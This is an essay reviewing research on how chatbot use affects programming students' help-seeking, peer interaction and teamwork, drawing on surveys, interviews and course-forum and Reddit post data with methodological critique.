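# Effects of chatbot use on students' communication, teamwork and peer interaction in programming courses

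## Which skills are at stake and how a chatbot could affect them

Students in programming courses have long learned much of how to write, read and repair code from one another. A beginner whose program fails asks the person at the next desk, posts the error on the course forum, or goes to office hours, when a teacher or teaching assistant takes questions. Many courses add pair programming, in which two people work on one program, one typing and the other reviewing, and regularly swap roles. Later courses add team projects. Since late 2022, students have also been able to ask a chatbot, which replies at once and at any hour. Chatbots here are programs such as ChatGPT that use a large language model to answer questions or write code in conversation. The question is whether students who rely heavily on them become worse at communicating, working in teams and dealing with other people.

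This matters because most graduates of these courses will write software in teams. In *The Role of Generative AI in Software Student CollaborAItion*, Kiesler, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that employers expect teamwork and that recent curriculum recommendations for computing list collaboration among a graduate's abilities. They also warn that students who interact more with generative AI and less with their peers could miss chances to learn how to behave in social situations, but theirs is a position paper and offers no data on this. The risk is also hard to test, partly because studies of "social effects" tend to group together outcomes that can change independently.

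### Behaviour, feeling and skill

Behaviour is how often students talk to each other about their work, whom they ask, and how many posts they write. Feeling includes loneliness and the sense of belonging in a course. Interaction skill is what a student can do with other people when the situation requires it: explain code to someone who has never seen it, listen to an objection, divide up a job, and settle a disagreement about design.

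A hypothetical student, Mara, asks her classmates about ten questions a week in her first term and two a week in her second, when she has a chatbot. At the end of each term, her teacher pairs her with a student she has never met and watches them work on a broken program. Both times, Mara explains her guesses clearly, asks what her partner thinks and notices when he is no longer following. Her communication skills are unchanged, even though she now asks her classmates far fewer questions.

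This is unsurprising. Mara may have learned to explain things long before university, or two conversations a week may be enough to keep her in practice. The eight conversations she no longer has may also have been mostly of the "what did you get for question three?" kind, which would have given her little practice. Her skill might still decline after two more years of this, but showing that would take evidence other than a count of her questions.

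Students' feelings are no more reliable as a guide to their social skills. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom, across all subjects. AI made 21% feel less lonely and 20% feel more lonely, while 59% said it made no difference. One respondent wrote that turning to AI instead of other people meant "losing independence and socialising skills". The student may well be right, but the comment is a belief about a skill, and no one observed the student with other people to check it.

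### Help-seeking

Much of the everyday contact at issue is help-seeking. *The Trees in the Forest* (Ko and Stephens-Martinez, 2024), a study of students in six university computing courses, sets out eight stages of help-seeking that the education researchers Karabenick and Dembo distinguished. A student works out whether there is a problem, whether it calls for help, whether to seek that help, what type to get and whom to ask, then asks for the help, gets it and uses it. The stages do not always happen in that order.

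A chatbot most directly affects the middle stages of the list. It makes choosing whom to ask easy. Asking a person means picking a moment, wording the question so that someone else can follow it, and risking a brush-off, whereas asking a chatbot can take only pasting in an error message. If seeking help trains interaction skill at all, it probably does so in these stages.

The type of help students seek also matters. In instrumental help-seeking, a student asks for an explanation in order to solve the problem alone ("why does my loop stop one item early?"). In executive help-seeking, the student asks for the finished answer ("can you send me your loop?"). In *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students*, Fong and colleagues pooled 108 studies with 37,941 participants and found small to moderate correlations, with instrumental help-seeking linked to higher achievement and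 executive help-seeking to lower. Executive help-seeking may not be the cause of the lower achievement, since students who are already failing have more reason to ask for the finished answer.

Classmates and chatbots can both give instrumental help, such as an explanation, or executive help, such as finished homework. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, sorted a sample of the messages that students in a Japanese Python course sent to the course's chatbot. Requests to write or complete code made up 42.67% in 2023, 7.87% in 2024 and 17.28% in 2025. Requests to check code rose from 8.00% to 52.25%, then fell to 23.27%. Asking for a check of one's own attempt is closer to instrumental help, although the log does not show whether students thought about the replies. Students who knew that the course kept their messages may also have gone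 elsewhere to ask for finished code.

### Six possible routes

The simplest way a chatbot could affect these skills is displacement, in which it replaces a conversation the student would otherwise have had with a person. A student who is stuck gets a workable answer from the chatbot and does not ask a classmate. The student then loses practice in phrasing a question for another person, and the classmate loses practice in explaining. If this happens, conversations about coursework should decline first, with the largest drop among students who send most of their questions to chatbots. Skills should decline later, provided those conversations were building them. There should also be spillover to classmates who do not use chatbots, since they too will find the forum quiet and fewer people in the habit of helping.

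Evidence for the first step is mixed. Ko and Stephens-Martinez (2026), in *Connecting Computing Students' External Help Resource Preferences and Internal Help Resource Usage*, studied 26 offerings of four computing courses, with 3,921 enrolments, and found that students' use of the course's own help fell in some courses but not in others. At the University of Illinois, Li, Koloutsou-Vakakis and colleagues (2026), in *University Students' Engagement with Generative AI*, found that 31.4% of the students they surveyed, most of them in engineering, considered office hours not quite useful. They suggest that chatbots may have taken over some of what office hours were for, but without answers to the same question from before chatbots, they cannot rule out that students already thought poorly of office hours.

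In mediation, a student asks a classmate for help, and the classmate puts the question to a chatbot and passes on the output. This habit came up repeatedly in the interviews with computing students reported in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025). The asker still practises asking, but the helper practises little, having neither diagnosed the problem nor put it into words. Mediation is harder to see because students have as many conversations as before, only with less content, so a count of messages between them would miss the change.

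In team projects, chatbots would probably affect these skills by changing the division of labour. Suppose four students are building a booking website, and one writes the database while another writes the pages that draw on it. Without a chatbot, the second student would have to ask the first how the database stores dates. With chatbots, each student can ask one instead, and they may get reasonable but different answers. If this is right, the separate parts should be ready sooner and the team should exchange fewer messages, but problems should surface late, when the parts have to fit together. The students would lose practice in agreeing on things early and keeping one another informed, and they might argue more just before the deadline.

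Chatbots may also have the opposite effect by freeing time for students to spend with other people. Stephenson and Armstrong collected a comment from a student who saved time on research and so could "enjoy time with friends more". If this is common, students should talk less about coursework, as they would under displacement, but spend at least as much time with other people overall. Forum and office-hour records would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask students how they spend the rest of the day. The freed time would not train every skill equally, since an evening with friends is good practice in listening but rather poor practice in explaining why a sorting function fails on an empty list.

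A chatbot may also make students less afraid to ask questions. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), an evaluation of a chatbot that draws on a module's own materials, reports that students felt anxious and hesitant about seeking help through the usual channels. Stephenson and Armstrong likewise quote a student who valued "asking questions without judgement". Students should then ask more questions overall, with the largest increase among those who used to ask nobody. For these students, the chatbot would not be replacing conversations with other people. How it would affect them later is unknown. Some may gain enough confidence from using the chatbot to speak up in class, while others may stay afraid of asking people because they never have to do it.

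Finally, a student may come to a conversation better prepared. If she has already fixed a missing bracket with the chatbot, she can spend her ten minutes with the teaching assistant on whether her whole approach makes sense. Human conversations should then become fewer but harder, with more instrumental questions. A course can also require such conversations. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course at Utah State University that allowed unrestricted chatbot use but required students to justify their code to a trained teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview after every weekly assignment. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark. Average exam scores did not differ significantly from those of two earlier years in which the course had banned chatbots. This is reassuring about cognitive outcomes,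 meaning what students learn of the subject itself, although the course had also moved its lectures to video that term. The study provides little evidence about interaction skill, because the exams were written and the researchers did not compare how well students explained code before and after the change.

These routes can all operate in the same classroom, and even in the same student. For example, a student may stop asking classmates about syntax and start asking a teaching assistant about design. A study that finds no average effect could therefore miss losses for some students and gains for others.

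### How common chatbot use is

For *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students*, Hou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 students in 2023 and a different 48 in 2024, nearly all at North American universities. The share who never used ChatGPT for help fell from 34.1% to 6.3%. The share who asked friends for help daily fell by 8.91 percentage points, while the share who asked weekly rose by 20.12 points. The samples are so small that one student accounts for about two points, and the fall in daily requests represents roughly four people. If there was a real change, students were asking friends for help less often but had not stopped asking.

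Those figures are now out of date. Henricksen and Gallagher (2026) surveyed 329 undergraduates in spring 2026 for *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, and found that 84% used generative AI at least once a week and 23% used it daily. Only 20 of the students studied computing, data or information science, and 18 of those used it at least weekly. Li and colleagues' larger Illinois survey is a better guide for people who program. It gathered 842 responses during 2025 and found that 56.1% of students used generative AI several times a day and 91.9% used it more than once a week. Seven students never used it. Students in computing-related subjects used it more than the rest.

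Some surveys have found lower use. In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, a survey of US students from October 2025, 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly. The survey covered all subjects, and technology, business and engineering students used AI most often. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), 15.5% of data science students said they had never used AI tools in coursework, though the paper suggests that some may have been reluctant to admit using them.

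Comparing users with non-users has become a poor way to study chatbots in a programming course, because few students are non-users and those few are probably unusual in other respects. Gallup found that ethical objections were the most common reason students gave for using AI little or not at all. Researchers have to compare amounts and kinds of use instead, or take the tools away temporarily, as one randomised trial did for two weeks.

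### What "heavy use" can mean

Most surveys of chatbot use ask about frequency, because students can answer quickly. Hours of use may be no more exact, since a student may leave a chatbot open all evening and ask only two questions. Years of use matter if the harm develops slowly. About half (51%) of the undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's poll had already used AI at school, and a student who had a chatbot throughout adolescence could have missed practice that a count of this month's questions would not reveal.

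Another factor is how much of the work a student hands over to a chatbot. Fowles and colleagues used keystroke logs to measure how much of the text in students' assignments was pasted, and found that the proportion rose once the course allowed chatbots. This is a rough measure of chatbot use, since students also paste from websites and their own earlier files. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 Dutch computing students about their use of generative AI for different tasks. Among vocational college students, 69% used it at least weekly to find and fix bugs, while 49.6% of research university students used it that often to generate code.

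Measuring chatbot use by frequency and by delegation can rank the same two students in opposite order. A student who asks thirty short questions a week about error messages but writes all her own code uses the chatbot more often than a classmate who opens it once to get the whole assignment done, but he delegates more. Self-reports may add further error, because Hou, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that students underestimate how much they use these tools. Neither measure shows how many of the questions students would otherwise have asked a person, which is what determines whether chatbot use displaces human interaction. The student who asks thirty questions a week may still meet classmates every week to work through problems together.

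## What students say about asking each other for help

Nobody records the questions students ask each other in person, so the most direct way to find out whether chatbots have replaced some of them is to ask students. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Eight used chatbots daily, seven sporadically and two not at all. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever a student brought up. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels and looked for patterns across interviews, a method called thematic analysis. This method is good for finding out what kinds of things happen but poor for estimating how often, so the counts below are a weak guide to computing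 students in general.

### Help that passes through a chatbot

Thirteen of the 17 students interviewed described mediation, in which help between classmates passes through a chatbot. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues, summarizing these interviews, write that students help each other less and "just 'chatgpt' all of their questions".

Suppose Ana asks Ben why her program prints every name twice. Without a chatbot, Ben would look at her code, ask what she changed last and try a few guesses, some of them wrong. Instead, he pastes her code into ChatGPT and sends her the reply. The answer may be better than Ben's own would have been, but Ana learns that she could have got it herself, so she has little reason to ask him next time. If exchanges usually go this way, mediation, where students pass on a chatbot's answers, leads to displacement, where they ask the chatbot instead of each other.

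One of the two non-users was affected too. A student who doesn't use ChatGPT still gets chatbot answers if her classmates pass her questions to it, and she has no group to join if they have stopped meeting to work through problems. A comparison of users with non-users in the same course would therefore miss part of the effect.

Some students also described feeling isolated and less motivated as they lost the support they had relied on. Some had noticed less variety in their classmates' solutions. This is plausible, since friends who each struggle with an exercise will probably write different programs, but if they all ask the same chatbot, their programs may be nearly the same. They then have less to argue about, and arguing about two working solutions is one of the few times beginners have to defend a design.

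Others described weaker ties between senior and junior students. An older student who explains recursion to a younger one may also mention which course to avoid and which company is hiring. In The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* (2025), the psychologist Jean Rhodes gives a similar example from academic advising. A chatbot asked "how do I change my major?" might point the student to the registrar's office, while an adviser might ask why the student wants to change. The article is journalism and has no data on programming students. It also describes a loss of contacts, which matters for a career, but a student with fewer contacts could still communicate well.

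### Comparing now with then

Hou, Man and colleagues concluded that AI "may be inadvertently destroying the very social fabric that supports meaningful learning". Their interviews are good evidence that mediation happens, because 13 people described it. They are weaker evidence of the change over time that "destroying" implies, because the students had to compare the present with what they remembered.

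Many students in 2024 had little basis for comparing university life before and after chatbots. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so students who started university in autumn 2023 had always had it available there. Those who started in 2020 met their first classmates during the pandemic, often online. A third-year student may also ask fewer people for help because she knows more or because her friends now take different courses, and she could easily attribute the change to chatbots because they arrived at about the same time.

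Teachers are better placed to notice changes over time because they see a new class every year. *Understanding Computing Instructors' Perceptions of Student Sense of Belonging* (Kanchi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine instructors of introductory computing at large public universities in the United States about how far students feel they belong. Five had noticed students engaging less in recent years. Only one blamed AI alone, saying that its rise "has led to the deterioration of student learning communities". Two others named both AI and COVID-19. Several also mentioned falling enrolment, which they thought made engagement harder. Nine interviews cannot separate these competing explanations for the decline.

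Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 computing instructors at nine US institutions about their rules on AI, and most remarked on changes in how students learn together. One instructor found students "solitary" and added, "At least before, when you cheated, you have to make friends." The instructor has a point, since copying homework from a classmate requires some contact with one. But the same instructor thought that students seemed more depressed, and depression can make people withdraw whether or not they use chatbots. Gu and colleagues caution that it is hard to attribute this solitude to generative AI.

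There is another reason to be cautious about the student interviews. One of the 17 students said that his classmates were becoming less social but that he himself had changed "only a little bit". If every student in a class said this, they could not all be right, because a class cannot become much less social if each of its members has hardly changed.

The student may have been an exception. He may also have underestimated how much he had changed, because the change was gradual and seemed sensible at each step. Or he may have overestimated the change in others, because it is easier to notice a classmate using ChatGPT than one who asked a friend the night before. The interview doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers who ask whether students in general have become less social could find a large decline, while those who ask students about themselves find a small one, even at the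 same school in the same week. Written records can help check such impressions. For example, *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) found that requests for peer explanations on Reddit forums about the SAT, an American college entrance test, did not fall immediately after ChatGPT's launch.

No one measured how well the 17 students could explain a program or settle a disagreement, so the interviews don't show whether any of them had become worse at either, even if their accounts were accurate.

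### Shame about asking, and shame about not asking

Seven of the 17 students interviewed brought up shame about using chatbots without being asked. Some of the other ten might have done so if asked, so seven is a minimum. Students called themselves "stupid", "foolish" and "lazy" for relying on the tools.

Three of the same researchers returned to this topic with new colleagues in *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026). Trained undergraduates interviewed 19 computing students at four US universities between July and November 2025. They asked how comfortable students were telling classmates, teaching assistants or professors about their AI use, and what had happened when someone saw them using it. The interviewers avoided asking directly about particular emotions.

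Most students hid their chatbot use by closing the tab, switching to another or dimming the screen. Eight said they were open about it with some people, such as close friends or those already using AI openly. One student felt "caught red-handed" when a neighbour asked whether that was AI on the screen. Another admitted to judging classmates who used ChatGPT in class, and therefore would not use it in front of strangers. Shame did not usually make students stop. Several said they had resolved to do without the chatbot but went back to it at the next deadline.

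Hiding chatbot use may matter more for communication between students than the shame does. A student who has pasted in code she does not understand risks being asked how it works if she shows it to a classmate. Hamilton and colleagues point out that when students hide their use, their classmates may overestimate or underestimate how common it is. This could partly explain why the student in the earlier interviews saw so much more change in others than in himself.

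Hamilton and colleagues also argue that shame about AI keeps some students away from office hours. Their main example is a student who had been using AI instead of visiting a professor, and who hesitated to go because "he knows that I'm struggling". The quotation fits the reverse explanation at least as well, since the student seems to have turned to the chatbot out of embarrassment about struggling.

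Students were embarrassed to ask for help long before chatbots. Rhodes, who has studied for decades how college students seek help, lists their excuses for not asking, such as not wanting to stand out and expecting no reply. Penney, Acharya and colleagues (2025) found that novice programmers distrusted ChatGPT's accuracy but still preferred it for basic conceptual questions, because asking it made them less anxious. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) reports that some students writing physics programs did not want to pester teaching assistants with constant questions or ones that seemed too simple. Scimex's *How do students feel about ChatGPT?* covers a global survey in which a quarter of the students found ChatGPT easier to interact with than colleagues.

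Gaskin, Blondeel and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbots Mitigate Help-Seeking Avoidance*, report that chatbots encouraged introverted and under-represented students to seek help. Some of the growth in chatbot use could therefore come from questions these students would never have asked a person.

The two kinds of shame can also reinforce each other. A student who fears looking stupid might ask the chatbot instead of a person, hand in something she only half understands, and then have a second reason to avoid people, who might find out. The evidence is mixed on whether openly allowing AI breaks this cycle. One instructor in Gu and colleagues' study told students in lectures that the concern was learning, not AI use, and found them much more willing to admit to using it. But Hamilton and colleagues heard about concealment and shame even from students whose teachers allowed AI.

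### Needing classmates less

Interviews with 17 people cannot show how common this is, but a small survey gives a somewhat better indication. In *Person is a person, a tool is a tool*, Hyrynsalmi, Tuape and Knutas (2025) surveyed 94 first-year software engineering students. Half used generative AI as their main source of help, and 43% said ChatGPT reduced their need to interact with peers. Yet the students generally recognised that social interaction and peer support were important for their learning.

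The 43% is the clearest figure available on how many students think a chatbot can stand in for a classmate. It is evidence for the first step of displacement, at least for a large minority. Even if the 94 students were a random sample of a larger group, though, the true share could easily be anywhere from 33% to 53%, and students who choose to answer a survey are seldom a random sample.

The 43% figure also concerns need, which is different from contact. One student may no longer need help finding a missing bracket but still spend every Tuesday afternoon in the lab talking with the same three friends. Another may need classmates as much as before but see them less because they no longer need her. The survey would count the first student among the 43% and leave out the second, although the second is the one who has lost practice.

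The figure also doesn't measure how much the need fell, since asking one fewer question a month and asking ten fewer a week both count as a reduction. First-year students have no earlier year at university for comparison, so they had to judge how much they would have needed their classmates without ChatGPT, which is hard to know. Some of the remaining 57% may have been unsure or never have thought about it, so they did not necessarily all find their need unchanged.

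Students can value peer support and still use a chatbot that makes it less necessary. When a student is stuck late at night, asking the chatbot is quicker, and one fewer question to a study group does it no visible harm. But if most members do this most nights, the group stops meeting, and all of them may regret it. The fact that students value peer support is therefore weak evidence that it will survive.

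### When students still choose a person

Which sources of help chatbots replace depends on which ones students used before. Hou, Mettille and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, asked computing students in 2023 how often they used seven sources of help. The most common was online search, which 70.2% used daily or hourly, followed by friends (31.9%), course forums (25.5%) and ChatGPT (23.4%). Students used teaching assistants least, with 59.6% asking them once a month or less. One student complained that the queue was too long in hard classes.

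In the repeated survey by Hou, Nguyen and colleagues, ChatGPT had risen by 2024 from fourth place among students' sources of help to nearly level with online search. Much of what it replaced may have been searching online for error messages, which doesn't involve talking to anyone. Students had few daily conversations with teaching assistants that ChatGPT could replace, but they had more with friends, with whom they also practise explaining things as equals.

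Several studies find that students still prefer people for some kinds of question. In *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI* (Penney, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), 20 novices studied a programming topic, ten with ChatGPT and ten with a human tutor over Discord. They liked ChatGPT's speed and convenience but hesitated to rely on it for entirely new topics, and generally preferred instructors and tutors for learning. They were happier to use ChatGPT when little was at stake or the topic was common. Their hesitation about new topics makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about a topic cannot spot a wrong answer, but this matters less as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

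Cybersecurity students gave similar ratings in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), which compared an AI tutor with the course's human teaching assistants. Of the students who had used both for a given purpose, 61.1% rated the AI tutor worse for clearing up confusion, 58.1% for understanding concepts and 50.4% for finding bugs. When students described the tutor's advantages in their own words, 25 mentioned that it was always available and eight mentioned lower social barriers, such as not feeling judged. The physics students likewise valued their teaching assistants and instructors for checking whether a model was right. One of them preferred AI for coding problems because a teaching assistant has no time to work through a whole program.

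*Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) describes a second programming course in which students wrote advice on getting help for future students. Most recommended office hours and the course staff, and some warned against using AI for large parts of the work. This advice may not reflect how the students themselves behaved.

These findings mostly concern different people from the interviews by Hou, Man and colleagues, which they appear to contradict. In the interviews, the people students prefer to chatbots are tutors, teaching assistants and instructors, who are experts and whose job is to help. Classmates aren't experts, so when a topic is new to everyone, students may prefer a chatbot to a classmate for the same reasons they prefer a tutor to a chatbot. Students could therefore keep taking their hardest questions to staff but stop asking each other, which would be consistent with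 both sets of studies.

The best evidence that students still ask classmates for help comes from a spring 2025 survey in the Netherlands by Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues. Students ranked the sources of help they used in a computing course. High school students put friends and classmates first. College and university students put online search first and ranked generative AI below friends. The university students' order had barely changed since a similar survey in 2023–24. The researchers saw no clear evidence of the "erosion" reported in the American interviews, and suggest that a more competitive climate or greater exposure to the tools might explain the difference.

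This sample is larger than in any of the interview studies, and it makes a general collapse of peer help in Dutch computing courses less likely. But a ranking does not show how often students use each source of help. A student who used to ask friends ten questions a week, and now asks friends three and a chatbot two, still ranks friends above the chatbot. The comparison also starts a year after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show what changed in that first year. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues propose interviews in the Netherlands about students' own habits, which would be a better test.

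Students may also value other people for reasons that have little to do with correct answers. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) studied two engineering courses with 140 students. Students said that group work gave them deeper understanding than AI alone, but they had just done activities that their teachers designed to combine group work with AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) examined how computing students respond to a tutor they believe is human or AI. Some reported talking casually to the human and using more direct, transactional language with the AI. If this is common, using a chatbot gives students little practice in the courtesies of asking a person for help.

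How often students ask classmates for help may depend on where they turn first. In the survey for *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, 87.6% of students preferred to try a problem on their own before seeking support. Students may well see using a chatbot as working on their own, and ask a classmate only about what the chatbot could not solve. If so, they would ask classmates fewer questions as chatbots improve, even if they liked asking people as much as before.

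## What course forums and office hours record

Course forums keep a dated record of every question and reply, whereas students may misremember how often they used to ask for help. Many large programming courses use Piazza or Ed, where classmates and staff can both answer. If chatbots replace conversations between people, posts per student should fall as chatbots spread. Forum logs miss the questions students ask classmates in person or in private group chats.

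### Eight semesters at North Carolina State University

*When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell* (Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, 2026) compares forum activity in two introductory courses from autumn 2021 to spring 2025. The data cover 1,731 students who agreed to take part. Of these, 1,029 took a course for engineers not majoring in computer science, which teaches MATLAB, a language for numerical work. The other 702 took computing students' second course, which teaches object-oriented programming in Java.

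The researchers counted every contribution a student made, including questions, answers and follow-ups. They treated autumn 2023 as the first semester of wide chatbot use, because they judged that few students had adopted the tools by that spring. In the engineering course, average contributions per student per semester fell from 3.98 to 1.78, a drop of 55.3%. In the Java course, the average fell from 26.65 to 22.14, a drop of 16.9%.

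The engineering course had the larger percentage drop in forum posts but lost fewer posts, about two per student over the semester. Its students also spent two hours and 45 minutes a week in a lab with teaching assistants, so writing two fewer posts is unlikely to have reduced their communication practice much. The Java students did most of their work outside class and used the forum far more, so a lasting drop in their posts would matter more.

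Both courses required students to post questions containing code privately, where only staff could see them. Zahn and colleagues counted these posts too, so the averages mix peer interaction with questions to staff. During the period when both courses used Piazza, the proportions of questions, answers and follow-ups stayed about the same, so there is no sign that students' answers to each other declined faster than their questions.

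Students could also hide their names from classmates, though not from staff. The anonymous share of contributions barely changed in the engineering course, from 26.0% to 24.4%, but rose from 21.0% to 28.6% in the Java course. Students in interviews often describe embarrassment about needing help, which might explain the rise. But students who earned an A made up a larger share of the Java course's anonymous posts after 2023 than before, which fits poorly with the idea that mainly struggling students hid their names. Students who post anonymously still practise wording a question, but their classmates don't find out whom they helped.

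In the Java course, the link between posting and grades also changed. Before autumn 2023, the amount students posted did not differ significantly by final grade (p = 0.302, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 30% of the time). Afterwards it did (p = 0.039), and students with lower grades posted significantly less than those with higher ones. In the engineering course, the link was weak in both periods.

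These results do not show that weaker students switched to chatbots while stronger ones stayed on the forum. The difference between the two groups was significant in one period and not in the other, but only a direct test of the change could show that it grew. Students heading for a low grade may also have posted less because they were giving up on the course.

### When the fall happened

In the Java course, the two lowest averages came at the end: 4.90 in autumn 2024 and 6.89 in spring 2025. These are so low that the two semesters before them must have been very busy for all four to average 22.14. The averages for autumn 2023 and spring 2024 can be worked out from the published figures. If each semester counts equally:

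4 × 22.14 − 4.90 − 6.89 = 76.77, and 76.77 ÷ 2 ≈ 38.4

If each student counts equally, the class sizes matter. The four semesters had 83, 26, 78 and 50 participants, 237 in all, of whom 109 belonged to the first two:

237 × 22.14 − 78 × 4.90 − 50 × 6.89 ≈ 4,520, and 4,520 ÷ 109 ≈ 41.5

By this calculation, students in the first two semesters after the cut-off contributed about 38 to 41 times each, roughly one and a half times the earlier average of 26.65. This conflicts with Zahn and colleagues' statement that participation stayed below its earlier level after the cut-off. One of the averages may contain an error, or some of them may not cover the same students as those listed in the paper.

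If the figures are right, activity on the Java forum did not decline during the first year of wide chatbot use. It then fell by about 85% in the second year, starting in autumn 2024, when both courses moved from Piazza to Ed. Ed sorts activity into fewer types, so the count may have missed some of what Piazza recorded, such as updates to existing posts. Students may also have liked Ed less.

The engineering course provides better evidence of an earlier decline. Its average was lower in every semester from autumn 2023 onwards than in any semester before then, and two of these lower semesters came before the move to Ed.

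The share of students who agreed to take part also changed. In the Java course, it ranged from 41.56% in spring 2022 to 9.57% in spring 2024, which left only 26 students. In a group that small, one student who posts 300 times raises the average by more than 11 posts. Students who consent may also be keener than the rest, which would make a semester with low consent look busier than it was. This could explain part of the surprisingly high figure for 2023–24. Consent in the engineering course also varied, between 26.23% and 60%.

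The rules on AI changed during the same period. The engineering course banned chatbots until autumn 2024, when it introduced an internal AI tool in the same semester as the new forum. The Java course kept its ban until spring 2025, then allowed Google's Gemini for basic tasks and some code. Students may have ignored the bans, but the timing of these changes makes it even harder to say what caused the decline. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot establish causes.

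### Telling a trend from a break

Comparing averages before and after an event can mislead even when the data are perfect. Suppose posts per student on a forum drop by two every semester: 30, 28, 26, 24, 22, 20, 18, 16. The average falls 30%, from 27 in the first four semesters to 19 in the last four, although no event in the middle affected posting.

Interrupted time-series analysis guards against this mistake. A researcher estimates the trend before the event, extends it past the event, and checks whether the later data depart from it. In the study of Reddit forums about the SAT, Koonchanok used this equation:

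log(μₜ) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·postₜ + β₃·rampₜ + γ(month of the year)

Here μₜ is the expected number of posts in month t, β₀ sets the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's launch. The variable "post" is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, so β₂ measures a sudden jump or drop. The variable "ramp" is 0 before the launch and then rises by one each month, so β₃ measures a change in the trend. The last term adjusts for seasons, since students post more at some times of year. Because the equation uses logarithms, a small coefficient such as −0.02 means a fall of about 2%.

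With the invented forum above, β₁ would absorb nearly all of the decline, while β₂ and β₃ would be close to zero.

The North Carolina data cover too few semesters for this method. Each course has eight semester averages, four on each side of the cut-off. The model needs four coefficients for the starting level, trend, jump and change of trend, a fifth for the difference between autumn and spring, and at least a sixth for the move to Ed. That leaves too little data to estimate how much the averages vary by chance. Having 1,731 students doesn't solve this, because an easier project or a new lecturer affects everyone who takes the course that semester.

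More students in the same eight semesters would also not help separate the effect of chatbots from that of the move to Ed. If many students first relied on chatbots in autumn 2024, or if chatbots had just become much better at the homework, that effect would start in the same semester as the move, and no regression could determine how much of the drop each caused. Data from a similar course that kept its platform would help.

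### A course that stayed on Piazza

*Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* gives enrolment, Piazza posts and office-hours visits for Virginia Tech's second programming course, also taught in Java. The rates below are its totals divided by enrolment.

| Semester | Students enrolled | Piazza posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | no figure |
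| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | no figure |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

At Virginia Tech, posts per student nearly halved in autumn 2024, the same semester that the Java forum in North Carolina collapsed. Virginia Tech had not changed platform, so the move to Ed may not fully explain the drop in North Carolina. But the Virginia Tech figures start after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether posting was already falling before it. They also come from one course with no control group, as its teachers point out.

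Office hour visits per student held up in autumn 2024, when forum posting fell, but dropped by nearly half the next semester. They rose again in autumn 2025, when the course first allowed chatbots. The course also introduced test retakes that semester, and students who wanted to look through their first attempt had to come to office hours. Some of the additional visits were surely for these reviews, which the teachers thought helped students get to know the staff. Students might also have been happier to see staff once they no longer had to hide chatbot use.

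Dividing by enrolment matters because fewer students are taking computing at some universities, and fewer students write fewer posts even if their habits stay the same. Student Life's *Computer science major sees a decline in major enrollment* (2026) reports a sharp fall in computer science majors at Washington University in St. Louis, followed by cuts in the number of teaching assistants. Such cuts could also lower visits per student if fewer office hours are offered.

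### Two studies of Reddit

Koonchanok had 36 monthly observations, from August 2021 to July 2024, all from the same platform. Keyword rules and a statistical classifier were used together to sort posts into 13,476 requests for peer explanations of particular questions and 20,897 requests for advice on strategy, such as how to plan one's study.

Requests for explanations were already falling by about 1.7% a month before ChatGPT launched, or nearly a fifth over a year. In a simple before-and-after comparison, much of that decline would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The estimated drop at launch was 7% (β₂ = −0.075), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.294), and the trend did not change significantly afterwards. Requests for strategy advice grew faster after the launch.

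Requests did not drop significantly overall, but the published estimate and its p-value imply that an immediate fall of up to about 19% would still be compatible with the data. Requests about mathematics fell by about 14% at launch (p = 0.026), although the paper's abstract reports no immediate decline in any subject. With three subjects tested, this result could be due to chance. If the drop was real, it was temporary, because the later change in trend would have brought requests back to their projected level in about nine months. Requests about writing, by contrast, fell behind their earlier trend at an increasing rate.

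Koonchanok used no control group, reasoning that ChatGPT reached all users at once. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used communities that ChatGPT could not easily replace as a control group. These were 90 hobby communities on Reddit, where people mostly share photos and projects. The researchers compared them with 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and technical problems, using posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the researchers could rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

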